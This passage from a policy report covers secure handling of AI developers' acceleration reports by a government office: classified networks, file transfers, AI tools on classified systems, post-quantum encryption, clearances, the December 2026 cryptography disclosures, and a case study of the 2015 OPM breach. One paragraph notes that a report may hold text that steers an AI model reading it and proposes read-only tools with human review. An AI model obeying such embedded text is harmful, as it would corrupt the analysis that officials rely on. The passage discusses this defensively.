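HSDN is probably the more natural Secret network for CAISSI, which belongs to a civilian department, but the NSA runs the hacking benchmark and will do much of its own work on military and intelligence networks. Before choosing a network, an office should ask which one its main correspondents use. Otherwise it may pay for a terminal that can't receive their messages.

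HSDN could also give some state officials access to classified federal analysis that they can't normally see. Cal OES helps to run the State Threat Assessment Center, California's main fusion centre, and many such centres have HSDN terminals. The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for state staff. A federal office could show the Secret comparison of developers to a few cleared California officials if it decided that they had a need to know. But those officials couldn't share it with the legislators writing the next law, which would limit its usefulness.

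JWICS suits only the small group that compares companies' figures with intelligence. If five of 20 analysts need it, a borrowed SCIF with shared terminals may be enough. Giving everyone a JWICS account would keep all the analysis in one place and be simpler to manage, but the whole staff would again face the longest clearance wait.

### Moving files between networks

Once the office has both an unclassified system and a Secret network, it has to move files between them, because every comparison of several developers uses CUI reports to produce a Secret table.

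The danger in moving a file up to the Secret network is malware, not disclosure, since everyone on that network is already allowed to see the file. In 2008 a malicious program on a flash drive infected US military computers and spread through both unclassified and classified networks. Agencies now heavily restrict removable drives. They either have a trained person scan each file and carry it across on a controlled disc, or use a device called a cross-domain solution, which checks files automatically and passes only approved formats. Some of these devices include a data diode, which has a light at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, so that nothing can physically travel back.

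Moving a file down is harder because a mistake releases secrets. For example, an analyst on the Secret network may want to ask a developer about its row in the table ranking four developers. If the analyst copies the row into a new spreadsheet, a hidden column could still contain the other three companies' scores. A chart pasted into a slide can also bring its whole data table with it. A cleared reviewer should therefore check every outgoing file and convert it to plain text, though retyping a short question on the unclassified side is safer. The reviewer must still check whether the question itself reveals anything secret.

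Review takes time, and if only one person does it, the office's work stops when that person is on holiday. The office can reduce transfers between the two systems by copying the complete company reports to the classified system in a quarterly batch, and by having analysts write their questions to developers on the unclassified system before they see the classified comparison. Writing the questions first also leaves a record that they came from the company's own figures. This won't work for questions that occur to analysts only because of the comparison, which may be the best ones.

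### Computing power and AI tools

Analysts need their tools on the same network as the files they analyse. A developer that reports a speed-up in its research may attach thousands of records of tasks its agents attempted. Checking the claim could mean rerunning the calculation without the easiest tasks, or having a model read the records to find tasks that a human had to finish. If the Secret terminal has only a word processor and an old spreadsheet program, the analyst will either accept the company's summary or be tempted to do the work elsewhere.

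AI models run on some classified networks. In 2024 Microsoft provided US intelligence agencies with an OpenAI model on a cloud with no internet connection, and Anthropic released models for classified work the following year. Models on these networks tend to be older than the public ones because each update has to pass its own security review. The office can rent capacity on an existing classified cloud or buy a server, which costs several hundred thousand dollars with eight leading AI chips. In its June order on AI, the White House told CISA to make it easier for federal agencies and state authorities to get defensive tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate. That could help the office defend its system, but the order doesn't provide for computing power for analysis.

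Using AI tools on these files raises two difficulties. Most of the strong American models come from companies that file the reports, so a developer's model might be reading its maker's claims or a rival's. On a disconnected network the maker can't receive what the model reads, but the model's judgements could still be biased. The office could check for this by giving the same records to models from two companies. A report could also contain text, put there deliberately or not, that steers the model reading it. The tool should be able to read the files but not send, change or delete them, and a person should check any finding the office plans to act on.

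### Protecting the archive against later decryption

A thief who copies encrypted files today may be able to read them later. Encryption usually takes two steps. A public-key method lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and a fast cipher then scrambles the file with that key. A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods in common use and recover the key from a recording of the exchange. Fast ciphers with long keys would hold up much better. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these public-key methods with ones that quantum computers aren't expected to break.

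In December 2026, NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to speed up the change at once, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It also stated that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. National security systems include the Secret and Top Secret networks, since NSA (2022) defined the term as networks that "contain classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence activities".

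British officials confirmed the discovery a day later. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre called it new and valid, but saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to use it. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, but named no algorithms. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

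A result from the same week points the other way, and some coverage confused the two. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's call to research in which Anthropic had weakened the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. The British agency and the joint statement both treat that research as separate. Anthropic found no practical way to break the new standards, but is somewhat less confident in them over the long run. That lower confidence is a reason to design the repository so that staff can easily replace its encryption. For the unclassified system, the office could also combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker would have to break both.

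This matters more the longer the contents stay sensitive. Computing figures soon go out of date, but a description of how a developer's monitoring works might still apply to the next version, and an intelligence comparison could expose a source who is still in place. The Secret addendum therefore needs the new encryption most, although it is also harder to copy.

The deadlines depend on which system holds the file. For national security systems, Otto reports that new purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Unclassified systems come under the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), which President Trump signed in June as Executive Order 14412. The order requires high-impact systems, and those the government designates as high-value, to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures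 by the end of 2031. A repository that the office rates as moderate would be exempt unless the government designated it as high-value, which is another reason to choose the high rating. The order doesn't cover a state's own systems, so Cal OES would have to set its own date.

Waiting until the 2030 deadline to adopt post-quantum encryption would be a mistake. If four developers report every quarter from January 2027, the office will receive 64 reports before the end of 2030. Re-encrypting the archive in 2030 would protect the office's copies, but not copies that somebody had already recorded in transit or taken from a backup. A new repository has no old files to convert, so starting with post-quantum encryption should cost little more than starting without it. The technology is already common. Martin reports the British agency's estimate that it protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

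The office should make the same demand when it buys equipment. The NSA warns that the code a device uses to check its built-in software may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so a server bought in 2027 without this demand could need replacing. The June order also told CAISSI's parent institute to start a trial move to post-quantum encryption on some of its own systems by mid-December 2026 and finish it by the end of 2027. If the office were inside CAISSI and its repository joined that trial, the people who wrote the new standards would be on hand to help install them.

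## Moving reports from company to government

A developer needs no clearance to send its own quarterly report to a government office, because the report is unclassified. Clearances become necessary when the government wants to reply with classified information, such as the model's score on the NSA's hacking test or a warning that a foreign intelligence service is targeting the developer's staff. Everyone in that conversation needs a clearance, including the developer's engineers, and the developer itself generally needs one too.

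### Clearing the company

A developer needs a facility clearance even if its engineers read classified information only in a government building, though it then doesn't need its own safe. The rules are in part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company can't apply for itself, so an agency or an already cleared company has to sponsor it. The sponsor may do so at any point in a contract or agreement when the company must see classified information, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints the regulations.

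Sponsorship is awkward for acceleration reports because a developer that files them under a statute has no contract with the office that receives them. The office would first have to sign an agreement explaining which classified material the developer must see, and why. The regulations allow a limited clearance for a single contract, agreement or circumstance, which would probably fit better than a general one.

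The developer then has to identify its senior manager and appoint two employees who are US citizens, one as facility security officer and one to run its defences against insider threats. According to the eCFR, they all undergo background investigations, as do any other key managers the government names. A chief executive who isn't a US citizen would be a serious obstacle. Directors who don't need classified information can usually skip the process if the board formally excludes them.

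Reviewing foreign ownership, control or influence may take more work. Companies must report on the standard form any foreign holding of 5% or more in a class of shares. Large AI developers have raised money abroad, with SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi investing in OpenAI, and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Singapore in Anthropic. Officials weigh factors including whether a foreign government owns part of the company and what security agreements the investor's country has with the United States. A company found to be under foreign influence stays ineligible until it has put protective measures in place, according to the eCFR. A board resolution that excludes the investor from classified matters may be enough if its stake is small, but if it controls the company, the government may require US citizens to vote its shares.

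A DCSA (2024) briefing for small businesses describes how the agency clears a company. Staff first check that the company needs access and that its forms are complete, and start the key managers' clearances. They then analyse the risks, negotiate any protective measures and decide whether to grant the clearance. DCSA oversees the company for as long as it holds the clearance.

It is unclear how long a company takes to get a facility clearance. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, an article by Jones on a jobs board for cleared workers, quotes DCSA as saying it cannot give a timeline. Companies have 20 days to submit their forms, and DCSA sends back 67% of the 1,500 to 1,700 packages it handles each year as incomplete.

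DCSA's (2026) plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2028 sets a target of 14 days from receipt of the package for 90% of cases and 30 days for the rest. The target for protective measures is 45 days on average. The plan gives no separate date for meeting these targets, but they depend on a new computer system that DCSA wants fully working by the end of September 2027. If the 14 days start only when a package is complete, DCSA could meet the target while most companies waited much longer.

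The managers' clearances are likely to take longest. According to figures published this autumn, contractors' staff waited an average of 197 days for Secret clearances. A developer that sends in its forms on day 20 might therefore get a final Secret facility clearance around day 217, after two more quarterly reports have come due. Interim clearances for the managers could shorten the wait, as could choosing a security officer who already has a clearance.

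DCSA doesn't publish a list of cleared companies, so outsiders have to infer which AI developers hold a facility clearance. Google and Microsoft sell cloud services for Top Secret work, which requires a cleared company in each group. But a clearance covers a particular legal entity, so a cloud business's clearance doesn't extend to the people who train the models, and much of Google DeepMind's staff is in London. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic run on classified networks, but partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir operate many of those systems, so this doesn't prove that either developer has a clearance.

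### What Anthropic asked for in 2025

Anthropic (2025) asked for classified channels between AI labs and intelligence agencies, and for faster clearances for people in the industry. It made these requests in a March 6, 2025, submission to the White House science office, which was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan.

The White House published the plan that July. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed its focus on security coordination and claimed that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the submission. The plan told defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders, but that instruction is general, and it's hard to find much sign of the faster clearances. Contractors' staff were still waiting 243 days for Top Secret clearance this autumn.

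There has been more progress on channels, but how much is uncertain. Executive Order 14409 provides for agencies to share classified test results with developers, and this year's talks about encryption stayed secret for months. Yet Gekker and colleagues list sharing classified threat intelligence with labs as something to build. The experts they consulted ranked trusted systems for sharing threats and incidents second in importance among the agenda's priorities. Some of the agenda's authors work for security companies that could profit from its advice, but this recommendation would mostly create work for governments.

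### Four ways to deliver a report

An encrypted web portal, like the one Cal OES uses, is the easiest method for everyone. In a careful design, the developer's computer encrypts the file before sending it, and the office keeps the decryption key on a computer with no internet connection. The web server then holds only encrypted files, which staff can move to the repository and delete from the server within hours. Developers' accounts should be able to upload but not download, so that someone who steals a password can't collect old reports.

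The portal's weak point is that it must always be connected to the internet. An intruder who takes over the server can't read the files already on it, but can change the web page so that the next developer's browser sends a readable copy elsewhere. A separate encryption program, which the developer installs once and checks, would prevent this, but it would also add a step that the developer's staff could get wrong on the day a report is due.

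Hand delivery avoids the internet. An employee takes an encrypted drive to the office, and somebody else sends the password separately. Four developers reporting every quarter would need 16 deliveries a year, most of them across the country. A courier can lose the drive, or someone can swap or infect it on the way, and an official has to plug it into a government computer. The office should open every drive on an isolated machine first. With that precaution, it could keep hand delivery for annexes too sensitive for the portal and for weeks when the portal is down.

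In a briefing, engineers explain the report in a secure room and leave no documents behind. Hackers have little to steal, and the officials can ask follow-up questions. But the only record is what the officials wrote down. They can't recalculate a figure they heard once, and an analyst who joins a year later can't check whether the developer has changed its account. Speakers also choose what to leave out. The office can reduce these problems by sending its questions beforehand and having both sides agree on a written note before anyone leaves. If the conversation covers classified material, the note has to stay in the secure room.

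Officials can also read the report on the developer's premises. They may see much more there than any company would send, including raw logs and internal discussions, and they can question the engineers in person. But the developer decides which files to provide, and its computers can record which pages the officials open, which shows the company what worries the government. The officials also can't compare the figures with a rival's or use their own software. To detect later changes to a document, they can take away its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file that would change if anyone altered a word. The hash helps only if the company keeps the original.

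For the quarterly report in the earlier example, the office could combine these routes by taking the CUI report through the portal, reading descriptions of unfixed weaknesses at the company, and passing on the model's benchmark score in a secure room. None of these routes suits a finding that can't wait for the end of the quarter. For an urgent finding, the developer needs the phone number of a cleared official who is on call, and its staff need to know that on an ordinary phone they should say only that they want a meeting.

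### Summaries for readers without clearances

Many people with a legitimate interest in the reports, such as state regulators and most congressional staff, can't read the classified parts. The usual solution is a summary without the sensitive details. Intelligence agencies often include one in the report, below a "tear line", so that staff can detach the lower part and send it on. Writing both versions at once is quicker than cutting the report down later, and it lets the person who knows the evidence choose the words.

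Suppose the Secret version states that Developer B's model went from solving 40% of the NSA's hacking tasks to 71% in one quarter, overtaking the estimate for a foreign programme. The summary might state only that one developer's model has become much better at hacking. A state legislator who reads it can't tell whether the company falls under the state's law, whether the improvement is alarming, or whether other countries already have the same ability. A well-informed reader could still guess the developer's name, because only four developers file reports and one of them may be about to release a model.

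Rounding can mislead too. If the office rounds every share to the nearest ten points, a rise from 15% to 24% disappears, since both become 20%, while a rise from 24% to 26% looks like a jump from 20% to 30%. Reporting the change as a band, such as "between five and ten points", protects the exact figures almost as well and avoids both errors.

Someone also needs to check that the office's summaries are fair, since the office could play down a finding that embarrassed it. A committee or state agency could have one cleared person read the original and confirm that nothing left out would change the conclusion. That person couldn't explain the reasons to colleagues, who would have to trust the verdict. The developer should see the summary before release to catch trade secrets, but shouldn't be able to veto it.

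### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI's discovery of weaknesses in current encryption tested most of these arrangements. According to their joint statement, both companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private talks went back to the summer, and that Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies hadn't cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

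| Audience | What it learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | The companies' progress on the mathematics behind encryption | Private talks from the summer |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | At least that the discovery was new, valid and about algorithms in use | Classified channels from its US partner |
| Operators of US classified and military networks | Which unapproved encryption methods to remove, and that they should hurry | NSA guidance, December 2 |
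| The public | Some encryption in use has weaknesses, with no immediate threat | Official statement, December 2; companies' statement, December 5 |

Martin reported that the British agency's chief technology officer wouldn't name the algorithms and referred questions about who had found the flaw to the NSA. A second government's confirmation was still useful, because no independent expert could check the claim in public.

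The public summary caused confusion at first. On December 2, the NSA urgently called for new encryption and also joined two other US bodies in a statement that described the threat as neither immediate nor widespread, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The messages were compatible, because the call was for the most sensitive networks and the statement was for everybody. But Anthropic had published separate research on the post-quantum standards two days earlier, and people struggled to tell which discovery the government meant.

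CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) described increasingly dire speculation filling the gap, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Cryptocurrencies plunged anyway. By Saturday a US official was assuring reporters that people didn't need to hoard food, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

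The companies' statement that day helped mainly by making clear that the weaknesses were separate from the new standards and from Anthropic's published papers. The government could have made both points on Wednesday without helping an attacker. It couldn't safely have said much more, because only a few families of public-key encryption are in wide use, and ruling them out one by one would soon reveal the weak one. The NSA told operators to remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, and although it didn't suggest that any were broken, even this practical advice gave people something to guess from.

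Anthropic handled its other findings, on the post-quantum standards, more openly. It showed them to outside cryptographers and the government, then published them. Independent experts could quickly explain why the attack wasn't practical. Withholding the method is easier to defend when the flaw is in encryption that people use now, particularly since defenders can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. A warning that AI research is speeding up has no such ready remedy, so officials would need more detail before they could act on it.

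Telling the government first also had consequences for the companies. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had. According to one of the Reuters sources, Anthropic has lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

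The NSA is considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and whether to require that it see significant findings first. In 2025 Anthropic wanted clearances so that its staff could learn more from the government. Under this proposal, staff without clearances could lose access to their own research, as some foreign cryptographers already fear. It isn't clear how the NSA would enforce such a rule, since officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

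OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide who sees such work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would continue the same research. The joint statement also warned that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

A developer that expects an acceleration report to lead to a pause in its work has a reason to report late or to understate how certain a result is. The office that collects these reports could publish in advance which kinds of findings would lead to a request to stop, and who would make the request. That would remove some of the fear, but a developer whose findings were close to the threshold would then know what to leave out of its reports.

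## The 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management

However a company delivers its report, the file ends up on a government computer. The best-documented theft from such computers happened in 2014 and 2015 at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. At the time, OPM ran most background investigations for security clearances, so its unclassified systems held what applicants had told the government about their debts, drug use, mental health and foreign contacts.

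The fullest account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report that the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year's investigation. The committee's Democrats rejected parts of it. The audits by OPM's inspector general are harder to accuse of hindsight, because the most detailed one came out in November 2014, five months before OPM knew about the largest thefts.

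### Two intruders

The earliest trace of a hacker dates from July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), but investigators found it only in 2015. OPM kept such poor logs that nobody can reconstruct what the hackers did for about 17 months after July 2012.

On March 20, 2014, US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's emergency team for computer attacks, told OPM that data was leaving its network. A third party, not OPM, had detected this. The intruder, whom the committee's staff call Hacker X1, stole manuals and other documents describing the systems that held background investigations. A witness who worked on the response told the committee that the documents may have included account names, machine names and network addresses.

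Sources disagree on whether OPM could have prevented this theft. According to the committee's timeline, it happened while OPM was already watching the intruder. But the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said the hackers had their "roadmap" before the warning arrived (Dark Reading, 2016).

OPM and other agencies watched X1 for about two months to learn how the hackers worked. If OPM expelled them too early, it might miss some of their ways back in, but each extra week brought them closer to the background files. On May 7, while the agencies were watching X1, Hacker X2 logged in as an employee of KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that did background investigations. X2 installed malware and a back door, and nobody noticed. Investigators never established how X2 got the KeyPoint login.

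OPM acted when X1 installed keystroke loggers on several database administrators' workstations. On May 27, in an operation it called the "Big Bang", OPM reset administrators' accounts, replaced compromised user accounts and took infected machines offline. This removed X1 but not X2. In June, X2 reached the mainframe that held the background files, and began copying them in July.

| What the hackers copied | When | Where OPM kept it | Count |
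|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals and system documents | By spring 2014 | OPM's network | Full extent unknown |
| Background-investigation files | July 3 to August 2014 | OPM's mainframe | 21.5 million people |
| Personnel records | December 15, 2014 | An Interior Department data centre | 4.2 million people |
| Fingerprints | Around March 26, 2015 | OPM's systems | 5.6 million people |

The exact dates for the background files and personnel records come from an internal government timeline that FCW obtained and reported in *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015).

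The 21.5 million consists of 19.7 million people who had applied for background checks and 1.8 million others, mostly applicants' spouses or other members of their households. The personnel and background-check counts overlap because many federal employees also had background files. Dark Reading gives a total of more than 22 million people, so roughly 3.5 million must have had both kinds of record stolen. The fingerprint count changed the most of the three, from the 1.1 million officials first announced to 5.6 million.

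The committee's staff attributed X1's intrusion to a group called Axiom and X2's to one called Deep Panda, according to Federal News Network. Security companies link both to China, but the committee didn't name a country. Its staff concluded that the two campaigns were probably connected and possibly coordinated.

### Discovery, and the argument over who made it

OPM found X2 on April 15, 2015, using equipment the agency had installed the previous December to decrypt and inspect traffic leaving its network. Two servers were contacting a website called opmsecurity.org, registered under Captain America's real name, Steve Rogers. Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer, told the House Oversight Committee (2016) that the malware was disguised as McAfee antivirus software. He was immediately certain it was malicious because OPM didn't use McAfee.

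US-CERT then loaded details of the malware into Einstein, the government's intrusion-detection system. Einstein recognised only known threats, so it could not detect the malware until someone else had identified it. On April 23, US-CERT found signs of the December theft in old records of network traffic. OPM announced the loss of the personnel records on June 4 and of the background files on July 9, just over a year after X2 had started copying them.

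The company CyTech Services was also credited with the discovery. It had demonstrated its forensic software at OPM on April 21 and 22 and found malware there. In June 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported CyTech's claim to have discovered the breach. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, investigated and concluded that OPM had discovered it five or six days before CyTech, according to the committee Democrats' *Evidence Obtained By Committee Debunks Claim That CyTech Was First to Discover* (2016).

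Republicans did not sign Cummings' letter (Nextgov, *The Puzzle of When the OPM Hack Was Discovered*, 2016). CyTech later claimed in a press release that the majority's report confirmed the company's "key role" in identifying and responding to the intrusion (PR Newswire, *House Oversight and Government Reform Committee Releases Comprehensive Report*, 2016).

The evidence that OPM found the malware before CyTech did is strong. Two US-CERT reports date the discovery to April 15 or 16, and an internal OPM email from April 17 mentions the malware. CyTech may still have found the same files independently, since its chief executive also described programs posing as McAfee. OPM made the matter harder to settle by wiping CyTech's device before returning it, even though the committee was already investigating the breach. The committee asked GAO whether OPM had broken the law by continuing to use CyTech's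 software without paying for it.

### Why the hackers succeeded

**Logins.** The White House had required all federal systems to use smart cards as well as passwords by the start of fiscal 2012. Michael Esser, the inspector general's head of audits, reported in *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015) that at the end of fiscal 2014 over 95% of OPM's workstations required a card to connect to the network, but none of its 47 major applications required one. The committee's staff, however, found that 99% of users needed only a password. The two percentages probably measure different things, because a card reader on an office computer doesn't stop somebody logging in from elsewhere.

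The majority report concluded that two-factor login for remote users, which OPM adopted in early 2015, would have blocked X2's continued access if it had been in place earlier. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, reached much the same view in a case study. Two-factor login would very likely have made the KeyPoint password useless on May 7, but it was less useful once X2 had a back door. The fingerprint data was stolen in late March 2015, apparently after the new login rule had taken effect.

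Requiring identity cards to log in to workstations cost little because most OPM workstations already used them. The agency extended the requirement to every user by June 2016. Adding card checks to each of the 47 applications would have cost more because some were old.

In fiscal 2014, 21 OPM systems were due for a new authorization to operate, and 11 didn't get one in time. Two of the 11 belonged to the office that ran background investigations, and two others hosted over 65% of the systems that OPM operated itself. The inspector general's office co-owned another.

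The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) recommended that OPM consider shutting down systems without a valid security authorization. OPM replied that it would keep authorizations current and avoid interruptions to its work, and it didn't shut any down. Its decision is understandable, because shutting down the background investigation systems would have stopped new clearances across much of the government.

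The missing paperwork explains the theft less well than the missing card checks do. X2 logged in with a valid password, which a signed form would not have stopped. But a proper assessment would have tested the login controls, and a named official would have had to accept in writing that a password was enough to protect millions of background files.

OPM didn't treat system authorizations as urgent even after the breach. In April 2015 its chief information officer extended the expired ones instead of renewing them, according to the next audit, posted on beSpacific. OPM reasoned that it was rebuilding its network and would have to authorize everything again. *OPM OIG Audit Finds Significant Problems Remain* (Dissent, 2015) reproduced the auditors' new count of up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization. In 2016 OPM ran an "authorization sprint" that produced 15 new authorizations,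 Federal News Network reported.

In 2014, the auditors had suggested including security compliance in the performance reviews of the managers who owned the systems. Those managers had to pay for authorizations from their own budgets and faced no consequences for missing one.

**Audit warnings.** The inspector general had reported serious weaknesses in OPM's security management since fiscal 2007. At a June 2015 hearing, Chaffetz read out warnings from six consecutive years (transcript in House Oversight Committee, *OPM*, 2016). In 2012 OPM's technology office disputed the auditors' rating, arguing that OPM had lost no sensitive data that year. The auditors replied that it had lost such data in numerous incidents.

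OPM did begin moving security work from part-time officers, many of whom lacked relevant training, to a central professional team. By late 2014 the team had four people, responsible for 17 of the 47 systems, and OPM's director had approved money to hire ten more. The auditors therefore raised their rating of OPM's security management in November 2014. X2 had finished copying the background files that August, and it took the personnel records in December.

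OPM had no complete list of its own servers and databases. Its main tool for spotting suspicious events received data from only 80% of major systems, and some of its monthly vulnerability scans failed because the scanner lacked the right login. OPM began recording traffic in and out of the background-investigation system only after it learned of X1, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). As a result, the committee's staff wrote, the country will never know for certain everything the hackers took.

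Repairing the scanner's login and listing the servers would have taken mainly staff time. Storing more logs costs money every year, but US-CERT used logs to find the December theft.

OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, told Congress that the agency's old systems couldn't necessarily support modern encryption. Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, testified that encryption wouldn't have helped, because an intruder with a user's login sees whatever the user sees, Federal News Network reported. That is true of encryption that unlocks automatically for anyone logged in. But encryption would have helped if OPM had kept the keys to old files on a separate machine that investigators used only when they reopened a case. Rebuilding the mainframe to work that way would have been expensive.

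OPM spent $7 million a year on cybersecurity from fiscal 2013 to 2015. Chaffetz called this the lowest among most agencies, but according to his committee's own report, the Small Business Administration spent less in two of those three years. OPM's spending was still very little for an agency with such files, and about a quarter of what the Department of Education spent in 2015.

Archuleta (2015), in *Statement of The Honorable Katherine Archuleta*, told the Senate that OPM had redirected nearly $70 million to security controls in fiscal 2014 and 2015. That is five times the amount in the annual cybersecurity figures for those years, so it probably includes general technology spending.

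The most expensive remedy was a new network. The inspector general warned in June 2015 that the project had a high risk of failure. In May 2016 the contractor's workers stopped turning up and the contractor defaulted, according to The Cipher Brief (2016).

### Who took the blame

Archuleta resigned in July 2015, the day after OPM announced the loss of the background files. CIO Dive reported the resignation alongside Esser's complaint of a "long history of systemic failures". Donna Seymour, the chief information officer, resigned the following February. The majority's report called the breach preventable and a failure of "culture and leadership, not technology", and accused OPM of misleading the public. For example, OPM said in July 2014 that X1 had taken no personal information, but the stolen documents included the names and partial Social Security numbers of some contractors.

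Cummings objected that this let contractors off too lightly. The House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) pointed out that X2 had used a contractor's credentials, that hackers had also stolen federal employees' data from contractors, and that the government's security requirements for them were inadequate. The memo also defended Seymour, whose new tools had found the malware. Both sides have a point, since KeyPoint lost control of the login and OPM required nothing more than a login for access.

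Outsiders had trouble checking OPM's account. When the committee asked for records on CyTech's visit, OPM sent more than 175 pages of visitor logs with almost everything blacked out. The committee had to issue a subpoena in February 2016, seven months after its first request. Contractors had handed over some of the same emails months earlier.

By mid-2016 OPM required two-factor login for everyone, allowed remote access only from government computers, and used software to stop Social Security numbers from leaving the network without permission. GAO's *Information Security* (2017) found that the agency had improved its controls but needed to improve them further.

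### Compensation and a new computer system

OPM first hired a company to provide credit monitoring for the 4.2 million people whose personnel records the hackers had taken. The contract was worth $20 million, nearly three times OPM's annual cybersecurity spending, and the inspector general found that officials had broken contracting rules in their hurry to award it. For the 21.5 million people whose background investigation records were taken, the government used a new contract arrangement open to all agencies, with an estimated value of $500 million. Congress later extended the protection from three years to ten.

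Victims also sued OPM and KeyPoint. A district court dismissed the cases in 2017, but an appeals court revived them in 2019, and in 2022 a judge approved a $63 million settlement. The government paid $60 million of it and KeyPoint's successor, Peraton, paid the rest. People who could show a financial loss linked to the breach could claim between $700 and $10,000. The settlement equaled less than $3 for each of the 21.5 million people affected.

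The government also took background investigations away from OPM. In 2016 President Obama made the Defense Department responsible for their computer systems, and in 2019 the investigations themselves moved to DCSA. The Defense Department began building the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS) in 2016 to replace OPM's old systems and expected to finish it in 2019.

NBIS is still unfinished. GAO testified in February 2026 that DCSA paused the project in early 2024 after missing several targets, then decided to modernise the old systems instead of building entirely new ones. The Defense Department spent $2.4 billion from fiscal 2017 to 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by fiscal 2031, for a total of $4.6 billion. Both sums cover running the old systems and developing the new one.

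GAO now considers the cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. Programme managers haven't worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they slipped, and they argue that doing so would misrepresent their flexible way of working. They now aim to finish development by the end of fiscal 2027 and switch off the old equipment in 2028. If they succeed, the replacement will arrive nine years late and 14 years after X2 copied the files.

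### What carries over to acceleration reports

The OPM files were unclassified, but Joel Brenner, a former senior lawyer at the NSA, called them "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service". Much of their value came from comparing them with other information. The CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers weren't in OPM's files. Anyone with a list of State Department employees at an embassy could identify possible CIA officers by looking for names missing from the files. The *Washington Post* reported that the CIA withdrew several officers from Beijing for this reason, according to Krebs on Security (2016).

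Acceleration reports could be misused in the same way. Requiring staff to compare developers only on a Secret network protects the office's ranking table, but not the company reports that go into it. The office's unclassified system may be the only place where one break-in would expose several companies' reports. This weakens the case for leaving the companies' text unclassified and is another reason to give that system the high security baseline.

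Old records made the OPM theft worse. Chaffetz said it affected people who had applied for federal jobs in the mid-1980s, including some who were never hired. ClearanceJobs (2016) quoted former intelligence officials who expected the damage to last for decades, until the people in the files were too old to be worth targeting. Most acceleration reports would lose their value much faster, but old computing figures would still help a thief see how quickly each company was speeding up.

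X1's theft of the manuals shows the need to protect files that are easy to overlook. A report repository would have network diagrams, user lists and the list of failed security tests that its assessors produce for the authorization to operate. An attacker would want these before the reports. Outside advisers and research-centre staff would have accounts, as KeyPoint's employees did, so they would need the same login checks as government analysts.

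The hackers might have changed files as well as copied them. A source in the intelligence community asked Brian Krebs, who runs Krebs on Security, whether the hackers could have granted clearances to people they had recruited, and Krebs never heard a good answer. An intruder could alter an acceleration report by lowering the reported share of code changes that nobody reviewed. The developer would still have the original, so the office that received the report could check its copy against the company's.

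A breach of AI reports would expose far fewer people than the OPM breach did, and much less personal data. A repository might name a few dozen engineers and officials, so the office wouldn't need to notify millions of people or pay for credit monitoring. The main victims would be a handful of companies, which, unlike OPM's job applicants, could respond by dropping their voluntary reports and putting only the legal minimum in the compulsory ones.

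A new office would also have no mainframe from the 1980s, so old equipment wouldn't prevent it from encrypting data or requiring more than a password to log in. With 20 analysts, it could require everyone to log in with a card from the first day.

Detecting a theft could be harder, however. X2 spent weeks copying the background files, and OPM missed it. Three years after the breach, only 27% of agencies could detect and investigate attempts to access large amounts of their data, according to Nextgov's *White House* (2018). Somebody could copy several years of quarterly reports in minutes, which might never set off an alarm for large transfers. The office would instead need a record of every file each person opens, and somebody to read it.

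## Other breaches of government records and what they show

OPM lost files about federal employees and job applicants. Hackers have also broken into government systems that held records more like acceleration reports, including companies' mandatory security plans and sealed court documents. People with permission to read the files caused other losses.

### Documents that companies gave to regulators

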